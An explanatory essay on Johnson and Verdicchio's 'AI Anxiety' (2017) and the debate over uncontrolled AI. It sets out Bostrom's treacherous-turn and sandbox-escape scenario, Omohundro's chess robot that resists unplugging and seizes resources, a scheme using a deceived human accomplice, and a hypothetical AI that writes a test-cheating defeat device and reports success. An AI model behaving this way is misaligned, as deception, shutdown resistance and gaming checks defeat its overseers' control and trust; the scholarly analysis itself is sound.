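# Johnson and Verdicchio's "AI Anxiety" (2017) and the idea of sociotechnical blindness

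## Warnings about uncontrolled AI, 2014 to 2016

*AI Anxiety* (2017) is an article by the philosopher Deborah G. Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio about the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will escape human control. The *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology* published it online on 22 June 2017 and in its September issue (volume 68, issue 9, pages 2267–2270). Johnson and Verdicchio call this fear "AI anxiety" and think much of it is misdirected. They argue that people who feel it look only at programs and forget the humans who build, install and maintain them, which they call "sociotechnical blindness". In their view, such people also confuse machine autonomy with human autonomy, and imagine a finished superintelligence without asking who made the decisions that led to it. Johnson and Verdicchio do not conclude that AI is safe, but they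 want the worry redirected to the people who fund AI, decide when it has been tested enough and put it to use.

The article is a comment on a public argument that was then about three years old, and it makes little sense without that argument.

### Public warnings and two open letters

In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). An existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), includes a longer quotation in which Musk offered the ranking as a guess and called for regulatory oversight,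 national and perhaps international, to stop people doing "something very foolish".

The physicist Stephen Hawking followed in December with a warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a BBC question about new software that helped him communicate by learning to predict his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he thought full AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete. The same report quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot and was less alarmed. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge for a "decently long time", but thought nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help, ignore or destroy us.

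Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates joined Musk and Hawking in voicing concern about AI in January 2015, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. A user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates replied, as quoted in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he said, their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern, and he did not understand why some people were unconcerned. He agreed with Musk and Hawking again in another Reddit session, which Hutt (2016) covered for the World Economic Forum in *Bill Gates on Reddit*.

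Each of these remarks was a few sentences long, and only Hawking's contained anything like a mechanism. Some critics had already pushed back by the time Johnson and Verdicchio wrote. "AI Anxiety" cites a blog post by the AI researcher Roger Schank, who complained that Hawking had no clue what AI was and feared a technology that reasons as humans do. Johnson and Verdicchio thought this complaint only began to address the confusion.

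The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce existential risks, took up the concern in two open letters. It held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, and Musk soon afterwards announced 10 million dollars for research grants. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the resulting letter on 11 January. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls for research on making AI beneficial as well as capable, in fields from law and economics to computer security, and sums up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions neither extinction nor takeover. The signatories included Musk and Hawking, but also Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Norvig and a good part of the field's establishment, so a signature is little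 evidence of what the signer thought of superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) concerns machines that select and attack targets without human intervention. Researchers presented it on 28 July 2015 at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,000 people working in AI and robotics had signed it, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). The signatories feared an arms race. Such weapons need no rare materials, so armies would mass-produce them, and terrorists, dictators and warlords would eventually buy them on the black market. The signatories proposed a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

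The danger in the weapons letter comes largely from people with bad purposes and machines that serve them well. That makes the letter a rather odd source for the statement in *AI Anxiety* that Gates, Musk and Hawking fear AI getting out of control, but it is the one Johnson and Verdicchio cite. They seem to have had a higher opinion of the letter than the citation suggests. In their longer companion paper, *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), they praise it for directing concern at human actors and contrast it with talk of uncontrollable AI.

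### Bostrom's takeover scenario

Johnson and Verdicchio had to turn to two writers, both signatories of the research letter, for arguments rather than remarks. One was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) came out a few months before Musk's and Hawking's warnings. The title refers to an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Academics took the book seriously. Brundage, for example, reviewed it respectfully in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), published in the journal *Futures*.

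Bostrom argues that human mental faculties are only slightly greater than those of other species, yet they let us pass on culture and so dominate the planet. He therefore expects much greater intelligence to bring extreme power. The premise is open to dispute. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, cites a critical review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. One participant asked why general intelligence should be the explanation for human success, when a special ability to store and communicate information might explain it just as well.

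The takeover begins with what Bostrom calls a seed AI, a system able to improve itself. Each improvement also makes the system better at finding the next one, so progress can accelerate. Hawking described this step in one sentence to the BBC. In Johnson and Verdicchio's summary, the AI, by now far more capable than its makers, then enters a "covert preparation phase" and works out in secret how to reach its long-term goals. In the phase of "overt implementation", it is strong enough not to need secrecy, and it begins a strike against humanity. From then on people have no control over events, and may be enslaved or extinct.

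In a passage of the book reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom explains why there would be a covert phase. He imagines decades in which driverless trucks and military drones cause accidents, and better software reliably reduces them. Engineers naturally conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a seed AI and tests it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. It behaves well, and its behavior improves as it becomes more intelligent, so the researchers let it out.

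The test is flawed because good behaviour in the sandbox does not show whether a system shares its makers' aims. A system that shares them will cooperate, but so will one with quite different aims if it can work out that open conflict would fail while it is weak. Those aims show in its behaviour only once it is strong enough to win, a change that Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

Bostrom adds a case in which nothing is hidden at first. An AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While its abilities are modest, it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, which is what everyone wanted. At some higher level of ability, it finds that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain is more reliable. *AI Anxiety* describes Bostrom's AI as "acquiring new goals" without direction from its designers. The AI in this example may well acquire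 new subgoals, but its final goal stays the same, and it gets out of control by pursuing that goal.

Bostrom's scenario also does not depend on the AI wanting to survive. He allows for an AI that accepts its own termination because it calculates that the programmers will build a successor with similar aims. He also objected early on to imagining a superintelligence as a particularly clever human being. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) describes the best-known illustration Bostrom devised to counter this habit, in which a superintelligence ends the human world because it wants more paper clips. Humans make many of the decisions in the early part of his scenario. Researchers build the seed AI, misread the tests and open the sandbox, and a large industry urges them on. People are absent only from the end state, which Johnson and Verdicchio call misleading.

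### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had a simpler argument and had been making it for longer. He presented it at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, after a talk on the ethics of military robots, and said that chess robots could be harmful too (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). He developed the argument in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), the paper Johnson and Verdicchio quote.

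The argument concerns a rational agent in the economist's sense. Omohundro's 2014 slides under the same title describe how one works. It has a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number, and a model of the world, which predicts what each available action would lead to. It takes the action with the highest expected utility and corrects the model in the light of what happens. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

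$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P(o | a)* is the probability of an outcome given the action, and *U(o)* is its score.

Now let the score be the number of chess games won against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post drawn from the paper, Omohundro considers roboticists' standard reassurance, "We can always unplug it!" To illustrate why he thinks it fails with invented numbers, suppose the robot can expect to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if someone unplugs it. Letting the roboticist reach the plug then scores 0. Trying to block him, with one chance in ten of success, has an expected score of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so the robot tries to block him. If he keeps trying to unplug it, stopping him for good scores higher still, and his death does not lower the score because the utility function counts only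 chess games.

The designers could subtract points for hurting people. With a penalty of 500 for any attempt to block the roboticist, blocking scores −400 and the robot lets him through. But if the robot expects 10,000 wins instead of 1,000, blocking scores +500 even with the penalty. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues more generally that simple fixes tend to create complex incentives, which bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form. He did not think the problem was extremely hard, but he thought it needed a proper science.

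A robot built to win at chess also has reason to acquire computing power and money, because more computation improves its play and money buys chess books and tutors. Acquiring either raises its expected number of wins, so where theft is the most effective way to get them, breaking into computers and robbing banks would serve its goal. Goals that a system pursues because they help with some other goal are called instrumental goals. Omohundro calls them "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. His list also includes making copies of oneself and guarding the utility function against change. A chess robot reprogrammed to play checkers as well would play less chess, so the change counts as a loss under its current utility function.

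The argument does not require the robot to be greedy, fear death or have free will. The robot resists being unplugged because it scores staying on higher than being switched off. Omohundro told his Memphis audience that he did not care what the goal was, or whether engineers had built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He has since said that the same logic covers companies, insect hives and bacteria, and he lists "anthropomorphizing" among the objections he kept hearing. He also admits exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

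The argument still makes the substantial assumptions that the robot's model includes the plug, the roboticist and the bank, and that the robot can act on them. A program that can only choose moves on a board cannot block anyone. Omohundro restricts his claim to sufficiently powerful systems for roughly this reason, and Johnson and Verdicchio strongly emphasise the point. The argument also needs a reason why real machines should resemble the textbook agent. Omohundro appeals to a theorem of economics that says an agent can be exploited if it does not act as if it maximised expected utility. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles. He predicts that a self-improving system will find and remove such faults in itself, but the theorem alone does not establish this.

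His wording and the paper's publicity could understandably have led readers to think the argument was about angry machines. He described the robot as a "killer" that behaves like a "paranoid human sociopath" fixated on chess. A press release for the paper, *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, went further and brought in *The Terminator*.

### The authors and the sociotechnical system

Johnson had worked on computers and responsibility for three decades before she joined this debate. Her *Computer Ethics* (1985) was the first major textbook on the subject, and she is usually counted among the field's founders. In 2008 she and Keith Miller argued against treating machines as moral agents in *Un-making Artificial Moral Agents*. She has long held that computer systems influence what people do but lack the mental states that moral agency requires, so people are answerable for them. When *AI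 Anxiety* appeared, she was in a department of engineering and society at the University of Virginia, and Verdicchio taught in an engineering department at the University of Bergamo.

Johnson and Verdicchio's main tool, the idea of a sociotechnical system, comes from science and technology studies, the field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other. Eric Trist, Ken Bamforth and Fred Emery of the Tavistock Institute in London coined the phrase in the middle of the twentieth century, before the field adopted it. They drew on their work with English coal miners to argue that managers should design machinery and the organisation of work together. Johnson and Verdicchio take their version from Wiebe Bijker, who writes of "sociotechnical ensembles", combinations of artefacts, human behaviour, social arrangements and meaning. From Bruno Latour they take the idea that designers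 delegate, dividing a task between people and things. In a heated office, a furnace burns fuel and a thermostat switches it on and off, but one person has decided where the controls go and another sets the temperature. Meaning counts as a component because some technologies cannot serve their purpose without it. A program for a new currency can run perfectly and still create no money until enough people accept its entries as payment. Similarly, a program that trades shares is a computational artefact, a piece of software considered apart from the people around it. It belongs to a larger sociotechnical system, the stock exchange, which includes investors, rules and the companies whose shares the program buys.

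## The argument of 2017 and its weak points

*AI Anxiety* traces the fear of uncontrolled AI to three mistakes: sociotechnical blindness, a confusion between human and machine autonomy, and a picture of technological development that skips the intermediate stages. Johnson and Verdicchio had already discussed the first two at greater length in *Reframing AI Discourse*, which *Minds and Machines* published online on 9 January 2017, five months before the shorter article. They wrote the longer paper for AI researchers, whom they hold partly responsible for what the public believes about AI research. It also contains nearly all of the technical argument, so it makes sense to read the two together.

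### Programs and AI systems

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that code by itself does nothing to the world. It has to run on a physical computer, the computer has to control something, such as a furnace or an aircraft, and people have to install the program and treat its output as meaningful. In their view, an AI system is the code plus all of this. They put the point very strongly, writing that AI "always and only operates in combination with people and social institutions".

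Johnson and Verdicchio's main objection to Bostrom's takeover scenario is that it supposes a future AI could keep going without people to maintain its machinery and institutions. They compare the scenario to a global stock exchange that trading bots have taken over and that carries on after people have lost interest in making money and no real companies stand behind the shares.

The comparison works for institutions and much less well for machinery. A share is a claim on a company only as long as people honour the claim, and without them the bots would just be exchanging numbers. But a solar panel produces electricity whether or not anyone recognises it as a solar panel. In the last phase of Bostrom's scenario, the AI covers the Earth with power plants and computing facilities, which don't depend on convention as a share price does, but do need repairs and spare parts. Bostrom answers that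 the AI would build its own infrastructure with nanotechnology, manufacturing things at the scale of molecules. This is a lot to assume, but Johnson and Verdicchio never discuss the assumption, and their objection holds only if it is false.

Bostrom had also written about actual trading bots. On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company used a program to sell a large number of futures contracts on a US share index, at a rate that depended on how easily the market seemed to be absorbing them. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and traded them among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which the selling program treated as a sign of high demand, so it sold faster. At the worst point the market had lost a trillion dollars in value, and some shares were trading for one cent and others for 100,000 dollars. An automatic circuit breaker then stopped trading in the contracts for five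 seconds, and prices soon began to recover. After the market closed, the exchanges and regulators cancelled every trade at a price at least 60% above or below its pre-crash level.

Much of this episode fits Johnson and Verdicchio's argument. People chose the flawed selling rule, and people decided afterwards which trades counted. But the circuit breaker, rather than a person, stopped the fall, because its designers had expected events too fast for anyone to respond to. Bostrom calls the story a digression, since the programs were not very intelligent and the threat was different in kind from the one that worries him. Still, for some minutes nobody was in control of a real stock exchange, even though it was full of people.

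### Two meanings of autonomy

In both papers, human autonomy is the capacity to decide, choose and act. This capacity makes people moral beings, because only a being that has it can conform to a rule. *Reframing AI Discourse* borrows a contrast from Kant. Leaves follow a law of nature when they turn towards the sun, but a person who keeps a promise acts on an idea of the law.

Johnson and Verdicchio start from three kinds of computational artefact. The simplest is a program in a computer, which turns digital input into digital output. A program with sensors, such as a thermostat, also takes in information from the physical world. A program with both sensors and actuators (parts that move) is a robot. Their usual example of a robot is the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner.

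Johnson and Verdicchio call an artefact autonomous to the extent that conditions in its environment determine its course of action while its program is running, without human intervention. They require more than running without human help, because a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers does that too, even though its programmer has fixed every step beforehand.

Johnson and Verdicchio illustrate autonomy with a software agent that buys shares. It connects to a server, compares companies by criteria written into its code and buys shares in the best one. If two companies tie, one version of the agent messages its user and buys shares in whichever company the user picks. Another version breaks the tie itself. It might choose the first name in alphabetical order or the older company, or it might generate a random digit and choose the first company on 0 to 4 and the second on 5 to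 9. Both versions act on market data, so their behavior is determined at run time, but the version that breaks ties without user input is more autonomous.

The random digit also makes the agent harder to predict. With the alphabetical rule, an observer who knew the rule and the state of the market could name the purchase in advance. With the random digit, the observer would also need the generator's formula and exact start time. If the generator relies on single photons striking a half-mirror, prediction is impossible even in principle. The agent has not acquired a will in any of these versions. It is still a modest program for buying shares, and its unpredictability comes from what its users don't know.

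This deflationary argument is useful, but its account of ignorance has a gap. *AI Anxiety* mentions that AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, made moves that surprised its own creators. The creators could see the whole board and had the program, but they could not do as much calculation as it did or play as well. More information about the input would not have helped them, and surprises of this sort become more common as a program gets better at its task.

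Johnson and Verdicchio think that when non-experts hear the word "autonomous", they imagine a machine that has free will and its own interests, and that its programming therefore cannot control. This is plausible, although neither paper offers a survey or an experiment to support it. They also think that some scholars make the same mistake, and their main example is Omohundro.

### The chess robot and the knife

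Johnson and Verdicchio write that Omohundro uses "self-protection", "drive" and even "goal" as if these words meant the same in a computer as in a person. In their account, he begins with a metaphor and ends with a chess robot that robs banks and kills people. They ask "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" To stab someone, a robot would need an arm that can grip a knife, software to move the arm, and sensors to locate the victim's vital organs, none of which it needs to play chess. In the longer paper they add that it would be irresponsible for a designer to include such equipment knowing that the robot would do anything to play chess.

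Omohundro's text does not support the complaint about words, even if his talk of killers and sociopaths invited it. By "drive" he just means an instrumental goal. He later put the argument in one sentence, saying that if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means no chess, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". He reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining this to friends.

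A machine needs only computational autonomy, not human autonomy, to fit that sentence. Johnson and Verdicchio define computational autonomy as settling on a course of action at run time, based on the machine's surroundings and without human intervention. Their trading agent ranks companies by a coded criterion and buys the top one. Omohundro's robot likewise ranks possible actions by a coded criterion and takes the top one, and some of those actions keep it switched on. The robot is a much more ambitious design, because it has far more options and needs a model of the world to compare them, but it is the same kind of machine.

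Johnson and Verdicchio object that, with current technology, self-protection in a robot would have to come from instructions that humans gave it. Omohundro can agree, since he argues that an instruction to win as many games as possible is enough to produce self-protection, even if nobody writes an instruction about it.

The complaint about equipment is stronger. Omohundro does not explain how a chess robot came to be able to kill anybody, and it is fair to ask how. But Johnson and Verdicchio added the knife, and much of what Omohundro describes does not require a physical weapon. A program could copy itself or break into other computers with only a network connection. Bostrom thinks an ordinary screen would be enough for a superintelligence if it could use the screen to win over one human accomplice. The robot might therefore have become dangerous because someone connected it to the internet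 to look up chess openings. *AI Anxiety* partly concedes this when it says that humans built a robot equipped with dangerous abilities "or, at least, endowed with the tools needed to acquire such skills".

### Limits on a machine that learns

*Reframing AI Discourse* replies that programming and hardware always limit what a machine can do, however unpredictable it is within those limits. Nobody can say exactly where a Roomba will go next, but it clearly won't fly or climb the walls, because it lacks the parts. It will also never compute the square root of 2 if its code contains no operation for doing so.

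Johnson and Verdicchio hold that this remains true when machines learn. They imagine a Roomba with a camera that learns to avoid objects likely to clog it and, from its owner's complaints, to leave Lego on the floor. It becomes harder to predict but remains a vacuum cleaner. Their extreme case is Microsoft's Twitter bot, which picked up racial slurs from other users and posted them until the company took it offline. They point out that only the content of the posts was unpredictable, and that the bot did not learn to use internet banking. Better testing, or closer attention in its first hours of use, might have prevented the slurs.

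These points are true, but they prove less than Johnson and Verdicchio want. Knowing what a machine cannot do is reassuring only if everything it can do is harmless. That is nearly true of a Roomba. It was not true of the Twitter bot, which did harm by posting text, as its designers had allowed it to do. The wider the range of permitted actions, the less reassurance the limits provide. A program with permission to run other programs on a networked computer has limits too, but internet banking may well fall within them.

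Learning also weakens the idea that one can find out what a machine will do by reading its code. Johnson and Verdicchio say that a robot can pull a trigger only if the relevant instruction is in its memory, whether a programmer put it there directly or it arrived "indirectly by means of machine learning". If it arrived by learning, programmers may not have written it or known about it. Johnson and Verdicchio rightly add that a machine able to conjure up acts out of nothing would be magic, but Omohundro's argument does not require such a machine.

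Johnson and Verdicchio bring a similar charge against the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who imagines a superintelligent machine directed to make all people happy. It might choose to do so through lobotomies, a daily dose of ecstasy or killing everyone. They answer that choosing, in existing machines, is a programmed process, and that human-like freedom of action would take a radical breakthrough. But Yampolskiy's machine could do these things without that freedom, by searching through ways to satisfy a badly written instruction and settling on one that its designers would have hated.

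The same paper also responds to a less futuristic argument, made by the philosopher Andreas Matthias in 2004. Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can justly be held responsible for what a machine does. He described an AIBO, a robot dog, that learns by trial and error that galloping prolongs its battery life. It gallops around an apartment and injures a small child. Matthias considers this unforeseeable and therefore nobody's fault. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that designers who gave the dog the ability to gallop and the goal of saving power should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles.

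For the AIBO this seems right, since a company that sells running robots for the home ought to think of children. As a general answer it is too easy, because it deals with a hazard that Matthias has already pointed out. A few lines later, Johnson and Verdicchio give a stronger reply. They argue that putting a machine that can harm people into the world is a human act, and that those who do it are responsible for the consequences, so designers are responsible even for an accident they could not have predicted in detail. But designers can be responsible for a machine they are unable to stop, and fear of uncontrolled AI is mostly about being unable to stop it.

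### Human decisions on the way to the endpoint

The third mistake, which only *AI Anxiety* treats separately, concerns time. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that futuristic scenarios describe an end point but leave out the steps leading to it. Even if superintelligence is possible, getting there would take "incredible technological leaps" and a great many decisions about what to fund, what to build and which tasks to hand over. They conclude that no outcome is inevitable "simply from the nature of computation". They accept that human decisions will become more distant from what machines do as the machines develop, but argue that those decisions will still have been part of the process.

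This criticism partly applies to Bostrom. He admits that no blueprint for a general AI exists, and he says that most of his book is about what happens after one arrives. But he spends a chapter on possible routes to superintelligence, including emulating a human brain in software, and he does not think a bad outcome is inevitable. He writes that people could in principle build a superintelligence that protects human values, and that their one advantage is that "we get to build the stuff".

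Bostrom and his critics therefore agree that people build the system, but building it doesn't guarantee that they will stay in control of it. A camper who lights a fire in a dry forest may be unable to put it out, even though the camper's own decisions led to the blaze.

In a scenario that Bostrom takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI-risk researcher, people are still taking part at a much later stage. An AI designs DNA and emails the designs to commercial laboratories, which make the material and send it out by courier. Someone whom the AI has paid, blackmailed or fooled mixes the contents of the vials, producing a primitive molecular machine that accepts the AI's instructions. The whole scenario is speculative, and the chemistry may be impossible. But it does take account of people, because it depends on laboratory staff, couriers and the person who mixes the vials, who all do something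 fairly ordinary without knowing the plan.

Johnson and Verdicchio are not quite consistent about control across their two papers. In the longer one, they call fear of AI misdirected because the behaviour of computational artefacts is "in the control of the humans that design them", which would settle the matter if it were true. They end the shorter one with a claim close to the opposite.

### "Follow the humans"

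Johnson and Verdicchio write in the conclusion of *AI Anxiety* that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control" and that this possibility is "already quite real for certain systems of today", though they don't name one. They think people may be tempted into negligence because automation promises so much. Turning the machines off may be possible, but the consequences of doing so grow as society comes to depend on them. And because humans don't all share the same interests, AI is likely to serve some people at the expense of others.

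Johnson and Verdicchio want the anxiety directed at the people who make the decisions, so they adapt the political adage "follow the money" to "follow the humans". They close by saying that fear and trepidation are justified because people will decide what kind of AI we get.

This advice is sensible, and much closer to the views of the writers Johnson and Verdicchio criticise than the earlier pages of their article suggest. Omohundro, one of those writers, begins the abstract of *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* with the military and economic pressures behind autonomous systems, and predicts harm unless designers take great care. He asks for machines with cooperative goals and for laws to restrain them. He and his critics disagree about the off switch. Johnson and Verdicchio worry about what society would lose by using it, while he doubts that a capable machine would let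 anyone reach it. They treat his argument as a slip from metaphor into reality and never answer that doubt.

Bostrom says more about the human side. He divides the problem of control into two principal–agent problems, the economist's term for the difficulty of getting someone else to act in your interest. The first is between the sponsor of an AI project and its developers, who may not share the sponsor's aims. Bostrom lists familiar remedies, such as background checks and independent auditors, and warns that a project with a tight budget or close rivals may skimp on them. "Follow the humans" fits this problem well. The second is between the project and the superintelligence it has built, and he thinks familiar methods would fail there. Following the humans in this case identifies who ought to solve the problem, but those people may not know how.

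The autonomous-weapons letter also makes the supposed opposition between alarm about machines and concern about people look less sharp. The shorter paper cites the letter for fears of runaway AI, while the longer one praises its attention to people. The Future of Life Institute (2015) lists both Musk and Hawking as notable signatories, so at least two of the three people *AI Anxiety* names as alarmed about machines had also signed a warning about people.

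## How the idea was developed and how its meaning changed, from 2018

About five weeks after *AI Anxiety* appeared, Johnson and Verdicchio submitted *AI, agency and responsibility* (2018), which asks who did it and who should answer for it when people and software do something wrong together. "Follow the humans" had left that question open. They take the Volkswagen emissions fraud as their test case and then imagine versions of it with much more capable machines.

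### Triadic agency and the Volkswagen fraud

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discovered that Volkswagen diesel engines contained a "defeat device", software that used the car's sensors to detect when the car was being tested. During a test, the software adjusted the catalytic converters and valves to reduce emissions. In ordinary driving it turned this equipment off, possibly to save fuel or improve performance, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

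Johnson and Verdicchio begin with two familiar senses of "agency". Causal agency is the power to affect what happens, which an alarm clock has. Intentional agency is the capacity to act on intentions. We might praise a friend for remembering that it was time to leave, but we would praise the clock only as a joke. The defeat device had causal agency because it made the fraud possible, but Johnson and Verdicchio know of nobody who held it responsible.

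They then introduce "triadic agency", which a user, a designer and an artefact exercise together. The user delegates a goal to the designer, who makes an artefact to achieve it. "User" here means whoever commissions the artefact, so in the Volkswagen case the users were the company's top managers, not the drivers. The managers wanted a car that met both the EPA standard and a performance target. By their account, the engineers realised that the engines would never meet the standard without significant investment, did not want to bring bad news and added the device on their own initiative. Johnson and Verdicchio think the managers' intentions still matter, because the managers set the goals and created a company in which engineers were afraid to report failure.

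This is a sensible description of the fraud, though an investigator could have identified the managers and engineers without it. It is also narrower than the sociotechnical system of the 2017 papers. For example, the triad leaves out the regulators, who ran a test that software could recognise. Johnson and Verdicchio chose its three members because they consider them the most powerful agents in such events. The triad is more useful when they change who the designer is.

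Suppose Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an AI that can write software, and tells it to pass the EPA test without making the car more expensive. The AI reports success, but the EPA later finds that it has written a defeat device much like the one from 2015. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that this AI has only causal agency and so can be neither malicious nor negligent. They look for responsibility among the managers, and also in an earlier triad made up of the managers who commissioned the AI, the human engineers who built it, and the AI itself. The managers might have asked for a machine that solved problems whether or not the solutions were legal, or the engineers might have failed to ask whether it would have to obey the law.

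The example is hard to reconcile with Johnson and Verdicchio's earlier dismissal of Yampolskiy's machine for making people happy. Nobody told the car-designing AI in their example to cheat, and no person wrote the cheating code. The AI had no intentions, but it still found a solution that satisfied the words of its instruction.

Johnson and Verdicchio also consider an "endpoint" case, in which a superintelligence fills all three roles by setting the goal, designing the solution and embodying it. They would trace the history back, perhaps a long way, to people who had delegated something to a machine. The charge against those people would more likely be negligence than malice. Johnson and Verdicchio say they have no interest in how humans enslaved by machines would share out the blame. They think that computation and intention are different kinds of thing. They admit that they have no decisive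 evidence against the opposite view, but add that the people who predict machines with intentions cannot provide evidence for it either.

Their reason for holding only humans responsible is practical. People who expect to answer for a result tend to take more care, so responsibility should fall on those who can make bad results less likely. This argument is stronger than the one about intentions, because it would hold even if software turned out to have intentions, as long as blaming the software did nothing to improve it. But a manager who fears prosecution may still not know how to get an AI that won't cheat on the test.

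Johnson and Verdicchio returned to the subject in *Ethical AI Is Not about AI* (2023), a three-page article in *Communications of the ACM* whose subtitle calls the equation "Ethics + AI = Ethical AI" questionable. They ask whether ethics is computational, since adding it to a program seems to require that the two be similar in kind. They suggest that social conventions and practices could bring the two together. The underlying idea is the same as in 2017, but they now criticize people who hope to build ethics into machines rather than people who fear that machines will acquire a will.

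### Policy and public discourse

Other scholars have used the 2017 papers in quite different ways. The clearest example of substantive use is *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020), which draws on the longer paper, *Reframing AI Discourse*, for its arguments about the word "autonomy" and about overlooked human choices. It then examines how AI researchers and policy documents define AI.

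In one of their surveys, 65% of 86 AI researchers preferred a definition based on how well a machine performs a task or reasons by rules, but 57% of the definitions in the policy documents emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. Of the 40 documents, 15 made recommendations about AI without defining it. For use in law, Krafft and colleagues recommend a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that refers to "human-defined objectives", and they cite Johnson and Verdicchio to support the idea that the goals of AI are human goals.

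The results count somewhat against Johnson and Verdicchio's view that AI researchers were partly responsible for the public's confusion. They suggest that researchers' own definitions are rather sober and that policy documents compare AI with humans more often. Still, someone can define AI as an imitation of human intelligence without believing that it has free will. Krafft and colleagues also suggest that human-like definitions may draw regulators' attention away from existing machines and towards hypothetical future ones, but they did not test this. In their other survey, of 98 researchers, 42% agreed that an existential threat to humanity was a relevant issue for AI research, and more than 80% said the same of economic inequality and of discrimination. Only 60% classed the Roomba, Johnson and Verdicchio's favourite example of a robot, as AI.

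Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, cite *AI Anxiety* once, in a list, as work on how newspapers represent AI. That is an odd description of a short conceptual article. Their analysis does not rely on the article, although their conclusion is close to Johnson and Verdicchio's complaint about inevitable futures. They compare texts from three sources: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI may cause human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. They find that each text presents the future as more or less settled unless people adopt its author's remedy.

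DAIR constantly examines who builds AI, who pays for it and who suffers from it. But according to Oldenburg and Papyshev, it treats the outcome as nearly fixed by existing structures of power, rather than by the nature of computation. If they are right, the finding is awkward for Johnson and Verdicchio, because it shows that a writer can focus on the people behind AI and still describe them as having little choice.

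In *Discourses of fear around AI and their implications*, Appedu and Qin (2025) make an argument similar to Johnson and Verdicchio's, though without citing them, for an audience of librarians and information scientists. They argue that stories about AI monsters draw attention away from the people and institutions responsible for technological change. Johnson and Verdicchio had treated this inattention as a mistake. Appedu and Qin add a motive, since frightening stories make industry leaders look like the only people able to save humanity.

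Their main example is Musk, who warned about summoning a demon and later invested heavily in AI. His behaviour fits their account, but it also fits a man who was sincerely worried and decided he would rather build AI himself. They offer no data to help distinguish between these explanations. They conclude that librarians should consider refusing to adopt AI, a practical conclusion that Johnson and Verdicchio never drew.

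### From an argument to a questionnaire

Psychologists and education researchers mostly come across "sociotechnical blindness" as part of a questionnaire. Wang and Wang published their Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale online in 2019, after analysing answers from 301 people. *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse* (Lemay, Basnet and Doleck, 2020) quotes their definition of AI anxiety as a response of "anxiety or fear that inhibits an individual from interacting with AI". This is very different from a fear of machines escaping human control. A clerk who dreads a training course on new software has AI anxiety in Wang and Wang's sense, even if she has no fear of a robot uprising.

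The scale consists of 21 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Eight concern learning to use AI, six concern losing jobs to it, three concern "AI configuration", meaning fear of humanoid machines, and four make up the factor called sociotechnical blindness. In the original study, this factor had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.917, a figure that *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* repeats. Cronbach's alpha normally runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently people answer a group of related items. This high value shows that people who agree strongly with one of the four statements tend to agree with the others, but it does not show that the statements measure blindness.

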